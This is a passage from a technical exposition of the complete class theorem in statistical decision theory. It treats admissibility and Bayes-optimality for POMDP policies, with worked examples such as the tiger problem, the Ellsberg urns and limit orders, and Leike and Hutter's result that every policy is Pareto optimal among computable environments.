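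Another option is to allow *finitely additive* priors. Such a prior can give probability zero to each of infinitely many separate intervals and probability one to their union, so it can represent taking a limit at infinity. David Heath and William Sudderth proved in 1978 that, when the loss is bounded and the agent can mix policies, a policy is extended admissible exactly when it is optimal for a finitely additive prior.

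### A problem with no admissible policies

Bayes-optimal policies can be essentially complete even when no policy is admissible. In *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2020) considers an agent that sees a sequence of symbols and assigns probabilities to each next symbol. The environment is the probability law μ that generates the sequence, and μ belongs to a known set C. The loss at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities are from the true ones. Lₙ(μ, ρ) is the expected total loss of predictor ρ over n steps.

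A *mixture predictor* assigns positive weights to a finite or countably infinite list of laws in C and updates the weights by Bayes's theorem. It is Bayes-optimal for the prior that these weights define. Ryabko proves that, for any set C and any predictor ρ, there is a mixture predictor ν such that, for every μ in C,

Lₙ(μ, ν) ≤ Lₙ(μ, ρ) + 8 log n + O(log log n).

Divided by n, the extra terms go to zero. If the risk is the long-run average loss, the mixture predictors are therefore essentially complete.

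There may still be no admissible predictor. Suppose C contains every fixed sequence of zeros and ones. For any predictor ρ, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which ρ gives probability at most one half, so ρ's loss on this sequence is at least one bit per step. We then mix ρ, with equal weights, with a predictor that gives this sequence probability one. The mixture's total loss is never more than one bit above ρ's, so its long-run average loss is no higher under any law. On the constructed sequence, its total loss is at most one bit, so its long-run average is zero. The mixture therefore dominates ρ, and since ρ was arbitrary, no predictor is admissible.

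Ryabko's guarantee covers only laws in C. In some cases where the true law lies outside C, every Bayesian combination of the predictors in C falls behind the best of them by an amount proportional to n, although some other predictor has an average shortfall that goes to zero.

### Which conditions do control problems break?

Θ can be compact even when its parameters are continuous. But a designer may know only that a motor's gain is a real number, or that the variance of a sensor's noise is positive, and neither the set of real numbers nor the set of positive numbers is compact. Restricting the parameter to a closed, bounded interval solves this problem, provided the interval contains the true value.

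An infinite horizon can make the risk discontinuous. Suppose a machine breaks down permanently with probability θ at each step, and each step with a broken machine costs 1. The long-run average cost is 0 if θ = 0, but 1 for every positive θ. Discounting removes this jump. If the cost at time t is multiplied by 0.99ᵗ, the expected total rises continuously from 0 at θ = 0 to 99 at θ = 1, and is about 9 at θ = 0.001. Without discounting or averaging, the total cost may be infinite, which violates even the few assumptions of the theorem on infinitesimal priors.

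Control engineers also often use losses that grow with the square of an error, so results that assume bounded losses do not apply. Brown's theorem allows unbounded losses but requires a convex set of actions, which rules out a heater that can only be on or off.

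## Does the theorem cover policies that act repeatedly on a partly hidden system?

The finite theorem, as stated so far, is about an agent that observes once and acts once. It also covers agents that act repeatedly on a partly hidden system, because the proof uses only each policy's risk in each environment, however many actions contribute to that risk.

### Wald's experiments in stages

Wald's 1950 book already allows for repeated decisions. The experimenter faces a sequence of random variables whose joint distribution is unknown. At each stage, the experimenter either stops and takes a final action or chooses more variables to observe, and this choice can depend on every value seen so far. A randomised policy uses a chance mechanism to make each choice.

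For example, an experimenter who plans to judge the sign of a normal mean from nine observations could take four first. If their average is far enough from zero, the experimenter stops and decides, and otherwise takes the other five. Wald notes that if the cutoff is large enough, this plan costs less on average and has almost the same expected loss from errors. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studies the same kind of choice, in which the agent can, at each stage, either stop and act or pay for more information.

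In all these problems, observing a variable does not change the distribution. One of Wald's examples is closer to control. A researcher wants to compare m varieties of a crop on m² plots of land, with one variety on each plot. Wald defines a variable for the yield that each plot would give with each variety. This makes m³ variables, and the researcher can observe only m² of them. Wald thus treats planting, which is an action on the field, as a choice of which variable to observe.

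In a control problem, actions also affect what happens later. Running a machine wears its bearing, so the noise it makes on Tuesday depends on whether it ran on Monday. Wald's device would need a separate variable for every sequence of actions, and each action would prevent the agent from observing the variables for sequences with a different action at that step. The agent also incurs a loss at every step, which can depend on states it never sees. Applying the finite theorem directly is simpler.

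### A whole policy as one decision rule

Suppose a POMDP has finitely many states, actions and observations and runs for N steps, and there are k possible environments, such as k possible initial states. We can treat a policy δ, with its instructions for every history, as a single decision rule that the agent adopts before the first step. Its expected total costs in the k environments are the coordinates of a point, as before. The finite theorem applies if the points for all policies form a polytope.

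There are finitely many deterministic policies. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) represent each one as a *policy tree*, with an action at the root and a branch for each observation that leads to the next action. With three actions, two observations and three steps, a tree has seven decision points, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 trees. With ten steps there are 3¹⁰²³, a 489-digit number.

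If the agent chooses a tree at random before it starts, its risks are a weighted average of the trees' risks, and the set of all such averages is a polytope. But a POMDP policy chooses each action at random, with probabilities that depend on the history so far. The two methods give the same set of risks if the agent remembers its history. This is a special case of a theorem about games that Harold Kuhn published in 1953.

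To see why, consider the probability of a history hₜ = (a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). It is the product of two factors:

P(hₜ | θ, δ) = w(hₜ) × g(hₜ, θ)

The first, w(hₜ), is the product of the policy's probabilities of choosing each action a₀, …, aₜ₋₁ given the history before it. The second, g(hₜ, θ), is the probability that the system produces the observations o₁, …, oₜ when the agent takes those actions. The system affects only the second factor, which does not depend on the policy.

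Now suppose the agent begins by choosing policy δᵢ with probability αᵢ. The first factor is then w(h) = Σᵢ αᵢ wᵢ(h). Another agent can make its choices along the way by taking action a after history h with probability

δ(a | h) = Σᵢ αᵢ wᵢ(h) δᵢ(a | h) / Σᵢ αᵢ wᵢ(h).

When we multiply these fractions along a history, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the same w(h). Every history therefore has the same probability for both agents in every environment. The hidden state's distribution given the history and the environment does not depend on the policy, so the expected costs are the same too. If the denominator is zero, neither agent reaches that history, so the second agent can take any action there.

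The reverse is easier to show, because an agent that randomises at each step could instead make all its random draws at the start, one for each possible history, and together these draws would specify a deterministic policy.

For example, suppose a machine's operator picks one of three plans at the start: repair the machine at once (probability 1/2), run it whatever happens (1/4), or run it until the first grinding noise and then repair it (1/4). The operator could produce the same behaviour by randomising at each step instead. They would repair the machine at the first step with probability 1/2. If they ran it, they would repair it at the first grinding noise with probability 1/2 rather than 1/4, because the two plans that begin by running the machine are equally likely. An agent that forgets its history cannot always adjust its probabilities in this way.

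The risk set is therefore a polytope, so the finite theorem holds in full, including the result that every admissible policy is optimal for some prior whose probabilities are all positive. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) states a similar result for a pair of POMDPs: a policy with full memory is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is optimal for some weighted mixture of the two. But if one weight is zero, an optimal policy may still be dominated, as it may when a policy acts only once.

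The argument extends to an infinite horizon if costs are discounted. Costs far in the future then have almost no weight, so the risk set is still closed and bounded. But it may have infinitely many corners, in which case some admissible policies may be optimal only for priors that give some environments zero probability.

### From a prior to a choice of action

By the theorem, each admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The agent can find an optimal policy for a given prior without comparing all the policy trees. Suppose first that it knows the transition probabilities T and the observation probabilities Z, so only the initial state is unknown. The prior is then its initial belief state b, where b(s) is the probability of state s.

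After action a and observation o, the agent updates b in two steps. It first predicts the next state by summing over the states that the system might have come from. It then applies Bayes's theorem to the observation:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The policy's probability of choosing action a does not appear, because it is the same for every hidden state and cancels.

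Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, but the robot stays where it is if it would hit the end of the corridor. It starts with probability 1/3 on each of the three ordinary squares. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has learned that it is probably at the east end, even though its two observations were identical.

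The belief state contains everything in the history that is relevant to future costs. Two histories that lead to the same b, with the same number of steps left, therefore have the same optimal continuations. Let Vₖ(b) be the smallest expected cost over the last k steps, with V₀(b) = 0. Then

Vₖ(b) = minₐ [ Σₛ b(s) c(s, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) Vₖ₋₁(b′) ],

where b′ is the updated belief after a and o. This is the *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who recognised that the backward reasoning of sequential statistics applies to many other decision problems. The agent first finds the best last action for every belief, then the best second-to-last action, and so on back to the start. In the one-step case, the agent could choose the best action for each observation separately. Here it can do the same for each history, once it knows the value of every possible continuation.

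The equation is closely connected to the geometry of the finite proof. Kaelbling and colleagues represent each policy tree by a vector of its expected payoffs, one for each initial state. Apart from the sign, this is the tree's risk vector, and its average under b is the Bayes risk. To save computation, their algorithms keep only the trees needed to obtain the best payoff at some belief. Sometimes a single other tree dominates a discarded one. In other cases it takes two trees, one better than the discarded tree at some beliefs and the other at the rest, and some mixture of the two is at least as good as the discarded tree in every state. The remaining trees correspond to corners of the admissible part of the risk set.

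### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also introduced the *tiger problem*, which is small enough to solve by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time, whichever door that is. Suppose the agent makes at most three decisions, and the problem ends when it opens a door.

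The two environments are "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right". There are 123 deterministic policies, including these five (the numbers are expected payoffs, so higher is better):

| Policy | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Listen three times | −3 | −3 |
| Listen once, then open the door away from the sound | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Listen twice, then open the door away from the sounds if they agree and listen again if they differ | 2.72 | 2.72 |
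| Listen three times, but open the right door instead of listening a third time if the first two sounds come from the left | 4.95 | −5.23 |
| Open the right door at once | 10 | −100 |

Listening throughout, without ever opening a door, dominates listening once and then opening one, whatever the prior. Under the second policy, the agent gains 10 with probability 0.85 and loses 100 with probability 0.15, an average of −6.5, and it has also lost 1 by listening.

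Waiting for two sounds that agree is much better. Wherever the tiger is, both sounds are right with probability 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.0225, and they differ with probability 0.255. Including the cost of listening, the expected payoff is

0.7225 × 8 + 0.0225 × (−102) + 0.255 × (−3) = 2.72.

This policy dominates the first two in the table but not the last two, which do better when the tiger is on the left.

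The Bellman equation confirms that it is optimal for an even prior. Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door has an expected payoff of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. Working backwards:

1. **Third decision.** Opening the right door is better than listening, which has a payoff of −1, only if p is above 0.9. After two sounds from the left, p is 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97, and opening the right door is worth about 6.68. After two sounds that differ, p is 0.5. Opening either door would then be worth −45, so the agent listens.
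2. **Second decision.** After one sound from the left, p is 0.85. Opening the right door is worth −6.5. If the agent listens, the second sound agrees with the first with probability 0.745, so listening is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 = 3.72. The case of one sound from the right is symmetrical.
3. **First decision.** Opening a door is worth −45, and listening is worth −1 + 3.72 = 2.72.

The same policy is optimal for any prior that gives "tiger on the left" a probability between about 0.22 and 0.78. Just above 0.78, the fourth policy in the table is better.

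In the original version, the game continues after the agent opens a door, and the tiger moves to a random side. Opening a door changes the hidden state and makes everything the agent has heard so far useless. With three decisions and an even prior, the best policy and its value are the same as before. For an infinite horizon with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If the sounds are only 65% accurate, it should keep listening until the difference is five.

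### When the model is also unknown

Often the agent doesn't know the transition and observation probabilities either. *On Dynamic Programming and Statistical Decision Theory* (Schal, 1979) connects the two theories for systems whose law of motion is not completely known. In this case, the environment θ consists of a model m and an initial state, and the prior covers both.

The resulting problem is a *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*. It treats the unknown model as a part of the hidden state that never changes. The agent keeps a joint belief b(m, s) and updates it as before, with each model's own probabilities:

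b′(m, s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a, m) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a, m) b(m, s)

The symbol ∝ means the agent must still divide by the total over all m and s′. The Bellman equation keeps its form, with (m, s) in place of s.

For example, suppose an operator repairs a worn bearing but does not know whether such repairs work 90% or 50% of the time, and considers the two models equally likely. Afterwards, a restored machine sounds quiet with probability 0.8 and a worn one with probability 0.2. If the machine sounds quiet, the probability that the repair worked rises from 0.7 to about 0.90, and the probability of the 90% model rises from 0.5 to about 0.60. The probability that the repair worked is now about 0.97 under the 90% model but 0.80 under the 50% model. The operator therefore needs the joint distribution of the model and the bearing's condition, because separate probabilities for each would omit this dependence.

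With two models and two states, the joint belief has only four entries. If the transition probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, the joint belief becomes a distribution over a continuous set. The Bellman equation still holds under some technical conditions, but it is usually impossible to solve exactly. The complete class theorem then also requires the conditions for infinite problems.

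Some researchers plan for the worst model instead of assuming a prior over models. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, consider a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations, such as the models of several experts who disagree. They seek the policy with the highest worst-case payoff, and show that this problem is a special case of planning in a single POMDP with a set of possible initial beliefs. For a finite horizon, this policy is a minimax policy in Wald's sense, so it is also Bayes-optimal for a least favourable prior over the models.

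Planning for several models need not be in a harder class of problems than planning for one. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that the finite-horizon problem is still in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the input size. This matches the classical bound for ordinary POMDPs.

### What should count as the environment?

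How informative the theorem is depends on what θ includes. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem knows that a fair coin decided where the tiger is. Everything uncertain has a known probability, so there is only one environment, and each policy has a single expected payoff. One policy dominates another whenever its expected payoff is higher, so "admissible" means "optimal". The only possible prior gives that environment probability one, so the theorem adds nothing.

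Many POMDP problems have this form, since their definition includes a known distribution over initial states. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, notes that the solution is still sometimes called the Bayes-optimal policy. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that belief states in these problems give the true probabilities of the hidden states, because the agent calculates them from a correct model. If the prior comes from the complete class theorem instead, it is only a set of weights for which the policy is optimal, and the belief states calculated from it need not match any real frequencies.

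If the tiger's location is unknown and has no given probability, there are two environments. Opening the right door at once is now admissible, because no other policy gets 10 when the tiger is on the left. When a coin decided the location, the same policy had a payoff of −45 and every other policy in the table dominated it.

Even with two environments, the theorem assumes that the sounds are 85% accurate. Demski objects that an argument for using probabilities should not start by assuming any, and proposes making each observation error part of the environment. One environment then has the tiger on the left and a correct first sound, another has the tiger on the left and a wrong first sound, and so on. The prior now contains every probability except those the agent uses to randomise.

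In the tiger problem this gives eight environments, from two locations and two possible results for each of the first two sounds. (A third sound comes too late to affect any decision.) Listening once and then opening the door away from the sound now has a payoff of 9 whenever the first sound is correct, so listening throughout, which has a payoff of −3, no longer dominates it. No other policy does either, because matching it in every environment where the first sound is correct requires listening first and then opening the same door. Listening once and then opening that door is Bayes-optimal for an agent who is sure that the first sound is correct. The theorem no longer excludes such a prior, because the 85% accuracy is no longer part of the problem.

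The number of environments also grows very quickly with the number of steps. If an agent has two actions and two possible observations, there are 2,046 action sequences of one to ten steps. A deterministic environment assigns one observation to each sequence, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ such environments. The set is still finite, so the theorem holds, but a policy can be admissible by doing well in only a few of these environments.

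### Histories with probability zero

A Bayes-optimal policy contains instructions for every history, but the prior does not constrain all of them. Suppose that after some history h the agent could reduce its expected remaining cost by an amount d. If it changed its plan for that history alone, its Bayes risk would fall by

P(h) × d,

where P(h) is the probability of reaching h under the prior and the policy. If P(h) is positive, the original plan was not optimal. If P(h) is zero, the change makes no difference to the Bayes risk, and the policy is equally optimal whatever it does after h.

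Some histories have probability zero because of the agent's own actions. An agent that opens a door at once will never hear a sound, so its plan for what to do after a sound has no effect on its risk in either environment. Kaelbling and colleagues simplify their solution of the original tiger problem by removing the instructions for belief states that the agent never reaches if it starts with an even prior and returns to it whenever it opens a door. An agent that started almost certain of the tiger's location might need those instructions.

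Other histories have probability zero because the prior excludes the environments in which they can happen. Suppose an operator's prior gives zero probability to every model in which a pump can leak, and the pump then leaks. The belief update now divides by zero, so it gives no new belief. The operator's policy can prescribe anything from then on, including running the pump until it is destroyed, and still be Bayes-optimal for that prior. This gap affects every later step, whereas in a single-action problem it would affect only that action.

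A prior that gives positive probability to every environment in Θ closes this gap for any history that the agent's own actions can lead to in at least one of those environments. It doesn't determine what the agent should do after an observation that is impossible in all of them. Very unlikely histories are also a problem if the agent computes its policy only approximately. A policy whose Bayes risk is within 0.1 of the minimum can still lose 100 more than necessary after a history with probability 0.001.

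## Is admissibility a good reason to choose a Bayes-optimal policy?

In a finite problem where the agent can randomise, every policy is either dominated or Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every environment positive probability. An agent that refuses to use a prior therefore either could do better in some environment without doing worse in any, or acts exactly as an agent with a prior could act. This is the main argument from the complete class theorem for choosing a Bayes-optimal policy. Its only assumption is that an agent should not keep a dominated policy when a better one is available, so it does not depend on the agent having beliefs or on beliefs having to obey the laws of probability.

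### Comparison with Dutch books and money pumps

Demski considers this a better foundation for Bayesian decision theory than two better-known arguments. The first concerns *Dutch books*, sets of bets that each seem fair to an agent but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives both "rain" and "no rain" a probability of 0.6. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1. The second argument concerns *money pumps*, which exploit circular preferences. Someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original flavour and less money.

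Demski finds both arguments useful in practice but objects that they depend on hypothetical opponents. People with inconsistent probabilities lose nothing if they never meet a bookmaker who exploits them, and believing something is not the same as being willing to bet on it. The complete class theorem instead concerns the decision the agent faces. Someone who points out a dominated policy can also help the agent by offering a better one, whereas the bookmaker only profits from the mistake.

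But the theorem doesn't support switching to just any Bayes-optimal policy, because the new policy might not dominate the old one, as Rougier warned. An agent can also sometimes find a dominating policy without using a prior.

### Agents that dislike unknown probabilities

Many people avoid *ambiguity*, meaning risks whose probabilities they don't know. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961, and Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested a variant of it. One urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls. Another holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. The agent bets on white, green or yellow, and wins a prize if a ball of that colour comes out of its urn.

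An agent that maximises its worst-case probability of winning will bet on white, which wins 49% of the time, because a bet on green or yellow might have no chance of winning. No prior makes white the best bet. If the agent expects a proportion g of the balls to be green, a bet on green wins with probability g and a bet on yellow with probability 1 − g, and the larger of these is at least 50%.

Howard Raiffa replied in 1961 that the agent can toss a fair coin and bet on green after heads and yellow after tails. This wins half the time whatever the second urn contains, so it dominates betting on white. Its worst case is also the best available, so an agent that cares only about the worst case should prefer it. The coin toss is also Bayes-optimal for an agent that expects green and yellow balls in equal numbers.

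The example is typical. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) shows that an agent that follows Wald's approach, including one that uses his minimax rule, always chooses as if maximising expected utility, even though its preferences may conflict with expected utility. Kuzmics and colleagues state that the result requires the agent to be able to randomise and to commit to the outcome. Without commitment, an agent that dislikes ambiguity faces an ambiguous bet again as soon as the coin lands, and may want to toss it again or bet on white after all.

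In the experiment, some subjects could choose only a colour. Others could also choose a coin toss that a third party would carry out for them. Some subjects first watched two videos, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other pointing out that the winning probability is unknown again once the coin has landed. Each subject made a single choice. The percentages who bet on white were:

| | No video | Both videos |
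|---|---|---|
| Colours only | 45% | 58% |
| Coin toss also available | 37% | 23% |

Each group had 54 to 60 people. The changes from left to right could be due to chance. The difference between 58% and 23% is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. Commitment therefore seems to matter to many people. Nearly a quarter of the subjects chose a dominated bet even when the better option was on the list and they had heard the argument for it.

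### Plans and later choices

A policy is a plan for every observation, made before any observation arrives. An agent that decides afresh after each observation may end up with a dominated policy even if each decision is reasonable by itself. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) gives an example from finance. A risk-neutral trader can buy or sell up to one unit of an asset whose final value will be 1 or −1. The trader thinks the probability that it will be 1 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, so the asset's expected value could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. A trader who sees the price first and maximises the worst-case expected gain buys if the price is below −0.5, sells if it is above 0.5, and otherwise does nothing.

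At any single price, not trading is Bayes-optimal for some prior. At a price of 0.2, it is optimal if the value is 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, because the expected value is then also 0.2. At a price of −0.2, the probability of 1 has to be 0.4. If the price carries no information about the value, no single prior makes not trading optimal at both prices.

A *limit order* is an instruction, given before the price is known, to trade at certain prices. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and consider an order to buy one unit below 0 and sell one unit above 0. It differs from the trader's behaviour only between −0.5 and 0.5. A quarter of the time it buys an extra unit, at an average price of −0.25, and a quarter of the time it sells an extra unit, at an average price of 0.25. If the final value is v, the extra expected gain is

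¼(v + 0.25) + ¼(0.25 − v) = 0.125.

The final value cancels out, so the order is better by 0.125 in both environments.

Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version of this result. They assume that the trader never chooses a limit order when another is better in every environment, and that either no single price has positive probability or the trader is not risk-seeking. Every limit order such a trader chooses then maximises expected utility for some prior, with the same attitude to risk. The trader doesn't have to toss a coin. If no single price has positive probability, the unpredictable price can provide the randomness instead.

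A worst-case trader who places the order in advance may want to cancel it later. If the price turns out to be 0.2, the order sells one unit of an asset whose expected value could be as high as 0.5. The worst-case expected loss is then 0.3, so the trader would rather not trade. An agent with a prior doesn't have this problem, because the best action to plan for an observation with positive probability is still the best action after seeing it. A controller that recomputes its worst-case action at every step may have the same problem as the trader. The theorem is a reason for the controller's designer to fix the whole policy in advance or use a prior.

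### Objections to the argument

The economist Charles Manski accepts the principle of dominance but gives expected utility no special status. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, Manski (2008) considers a farmer who must choose a crop without knowing future prices and harvests. Standard axioms for expected utility require the farmer's choices to be consistent across many hypothetical menus of crops. Manski replies that the farmer faces only one menu and wants to make a profit from it. When probabilities are unknown, he finds only the rule against choosing dominated actions compelling enough for everyone to accept.

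Demski agrees with much of Manski's *Actualist rationality* (2011) but reports that Manski also dismisses the complete class theorem. Demski thinks the theorem answers Manski's concerns because it applies dominance only within the problem at hand.

The two positions permit almost the same choices when the agent can mix its options. If the farmer must plant the whole field with one crop, he may choose one like the third action in Demski's example, which no single action dominates and no prior supports. But if he can divide the field, planting half with each of two other crops may dominate that choice, as tossing a coin dominated the third action. In a finite problem with such mixtures, Manski and a Bayesian whose prior has no zeros would disagree only about how to choose among the undominated policies.

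That disagreement matters because the theorem doesn't describe how to make a choice. The reader jessicata objects that the theorem shows only that one can rationalise an undominated outcome as the maximum of a weighted sum. As an example, jessicata cites *Nash bargaining*, which maximises the product of two people's gains. If they divide $10 and value money equally, it gives them $5 each. No weights single out that division, because with equal weights every division has the same weighted sum and is therefore optimal, and with unequal weights the best division gives everything to one person. Demski basically accepts the criticism.

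An engineer who tunes a controller by trial and error is in a similar position. If the result is admissible, there is a prior for which it is optimal, but the engineer didn't use that prior and may not be able to find it. The prior can still be useful as a check. In the signal example, "always take action 1" is optimal only if state 1 has probability at least 0.8, so an engineer who thinks the two states are equally likely has a reason to reconsider that policy.

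The theorem also assumes a loss function. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that agents must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. He grants that the complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that agents ought to have them. Demski sketches a way to derive the loss without some of the usual axioms, but the derivation still starts from a ranking of policies in each environment.

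Suppose a designer cares about both costs and injuries but has no exchange rate between them. With k environments, each policy has 2k risks, and the finite proof still works with these as coordinates. An undominated policy minimises a weighted sum of the risks. The weights combine a prior with exchange rates between costs and injuries, which may differ from one environment to another. The theorem gives the designer no reason to settle on a single rate.

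Admissibility also gives no reason to choose one prior over another. If an agent is 99% sure of state 1 and takes action 1 regardless of the signal, its policy is admissible, but it will be wrong every time if the true state is 2. How serious this weakness is depends on how many policies are admissible in a given problem.

### Problems where admissibility excludes many policies or none

Suppose a government must decide whether to adopt a programme with unknown effect μ. It sees a study result y, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and gains μ if it adopts the programme. A *threshold rule* adopts the programme when y exceeds some number c. In 1956, Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin proved that it is enough to consider threshold rules in a broad family of problems that includes this one. In the normal case, every other rule is dominated by a threshold rule.

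To see why, take any other rule and choose c so that the threshold rule adopts the programme as often as that rule does when μ = 0. High values of y are relatively more common when μ is larger. The threshold rule adopts after those values, so it adopts more often than the other rule for every positive μ and less often for every negative μ. For example, a rule that tosses a fair coin adopts half the time whatever μ is. A rule that adopts whenever y is above 0 also adopts half the time if μ = 0, but it adopts 84% of the time if μ = 1 and only 16% of the time if μ = −1.

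This changes completely if the data cannot show which action is right. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) considers a government that has results only from other countries. In the simplest case, it has one foreign study of a programme. The programme's effect is μ₁ abroad and μ₀ at home, and the two differ by at most k. If μ₁ is between −k and k, μ₀ could be positive or negative, and even unlimited foreign data would not reveal which. The problem is then only *partially identified*.

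Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible in such problems. Suppose that rule d′ dominated rule d, and take any μ₁ between −k and k. Then d′ must adopt the programme at least as often as d when μ₀ is positive, and at most as often when μ₀ is negative. The study results have the same distribution in both cases, so the two rules must adopt equally often for every μ₁ in this range. For normally distributed data, this is possible only if the rules are the same, apart from observations with probability zero, so d′ cannot dominate d.

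Even the rule "adopt the programme only if the foreign study finds that it does harm" is admissible. It is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives equal probability to two environments, one with μ₁ = −k/2 and μ₀ = k/4, and the other with both signs reversed. Any change to the rule makes it perform worse in some environment, even if the change is only to adopt the programme after an extremely favourable result, such as y = k + 10. Such a result has a small positive probability even if μ₁ = 0, and in some environments with μ₁ = 0 the programme does harm at home.

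Other criteria that avoid priors also have problems here. The rule with the best worst-case welfare ignores the data and keeps the status quo. Another criterion is to minimise the largest *regret*, the shortfall from the best action for the true environment. If the range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many rules achieve the minimum, and all of them sometimes randomise.

Montiel Olea and colleagues make admissibility more selective by grouping environments that share the same value of μ₁, which is what the data can reveal here. For each value, they take a rule's largest expected regret over everything the data leave open. When they compare rules on these figures, the rule that always tosses a fair coin is dominated. Admissibility excludes that rule only because the comparison already assumes caution about what the data leave open.

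### Every policy is admissible among all computable environments

For agents that act repeatedly, a large enough class of environments has the same effect. *AIXI*, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment (roughly, those a computer program can simulate). Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, or admissible. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

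Suppose that some policy π′ dominates π. The two must then choose different actions after some history h that both can produce, at a time when later rewards still count. Let a be the action that π takes after h. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π:

1. It first produces the observations and rewards in h, whatever the agent does.
2. If the agent then takes action a, it receives the maximum reward, 1, at every later step.
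3. If the agent takes any other action, it receives 0 at every later step.

Both policies earn the same reward up to the end of h. After that, π receives the maximum and π′ receives nothing, so π′ does not dominate π. The environment is computable even if π is not, because a program only has to store h and a. It is also a POMDP with finitely many states, so every policy is admissible in the class of all such POMDPs too. If a machine's operator considers all these POMDPs possible, even a maintenance policy that never repairs the machine is admissible.

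Leike and Hutter also construct priors that make bad policies Bayes-optimal. Let π be any computable policy, and let ξ be the average of all computable environments under an ordinary prior with no zeros. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once it deviates. The *dogmatic prior* combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. (The weights add up to less than one, which their definition of a prior allows.) While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights, which stay at 1 to ε.

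We measure a policy's value on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every remaining step. If the agent deviates from π, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same value under both ν and ξ. If that value is above ε, the agent's only optimal action is the one that π prescribes.

For example, a policy that predicts one bit in three correctly gets an average reward of 1/3. An agent with a suitable dogmatic prior sticks to this policy, even though random guessing would get 1/2. Its prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, including those in which deviating would be better. In a finite problem, a policy that is Bayes-optimal under a prior without zeros is guaranteed to be admissible, but this guarantee rules nothing out when every policy is admissible.

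An agent with a finite lifetime has only finitely many possible histories, so ε can be smaller than the value of following π after any of them. Leike and Hutter conclude that for every policy, computable or not, some prior without zeros makes the policy's actions the only optimal ones throughout the agent's life.

With a finite lifetime of m steps, there is also an *indifference prior* under which all policies are optimal. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Under this prior, a hidden random bit at each step determines whether the environment receives the agent's action or the opposite one. Whatever the agent does, the environment receives each sequence of m actions with the same probability, so every policy has the same expected reward.

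Leike and Hutter call the computers behind these priors unnatural. AIXI's prior usually comes from a universal computer and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs on that computer. One could try to exclude unnatural computers by requiring that the computer can imitate a standard one with only a short additional program. But the dogmatic prior passes this test, since the additional program takes only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or about seven bits for ε = 0.01. The test also requires choosing a standard computer, which raises the original problem again.

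### Restrictions that give admissibility content

Admissibility can exclude a policy only if some change to it does no harm in any environment, so the designer must know something that holds in all of them. In the signal example, suppose the designer doesn't know the signal's accuracy q. If q can be anything from 0 to 1, reversing the signal is admissible, because it is the only policy that makes no errors in either state when q = 0. If the designer knows that q is at least 0.5, following the signal dominates reversing it, because following has risk 1 − q and reversing has risk q. The designer only needs to know that the signal is no worse than chance, not its exact accuracy or a probability distribution over it.

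A thermostat's designer similarly knows that heating doesn't cool a room. The threshold rules for adopting a programme also rely on knowing that a better study result is always evidence of a larger benefit. With partial identification, that link is missing in some environments, and Montiel Olea and colleagues' proof shows that even a narrow range of such environments makes every rule admissible.

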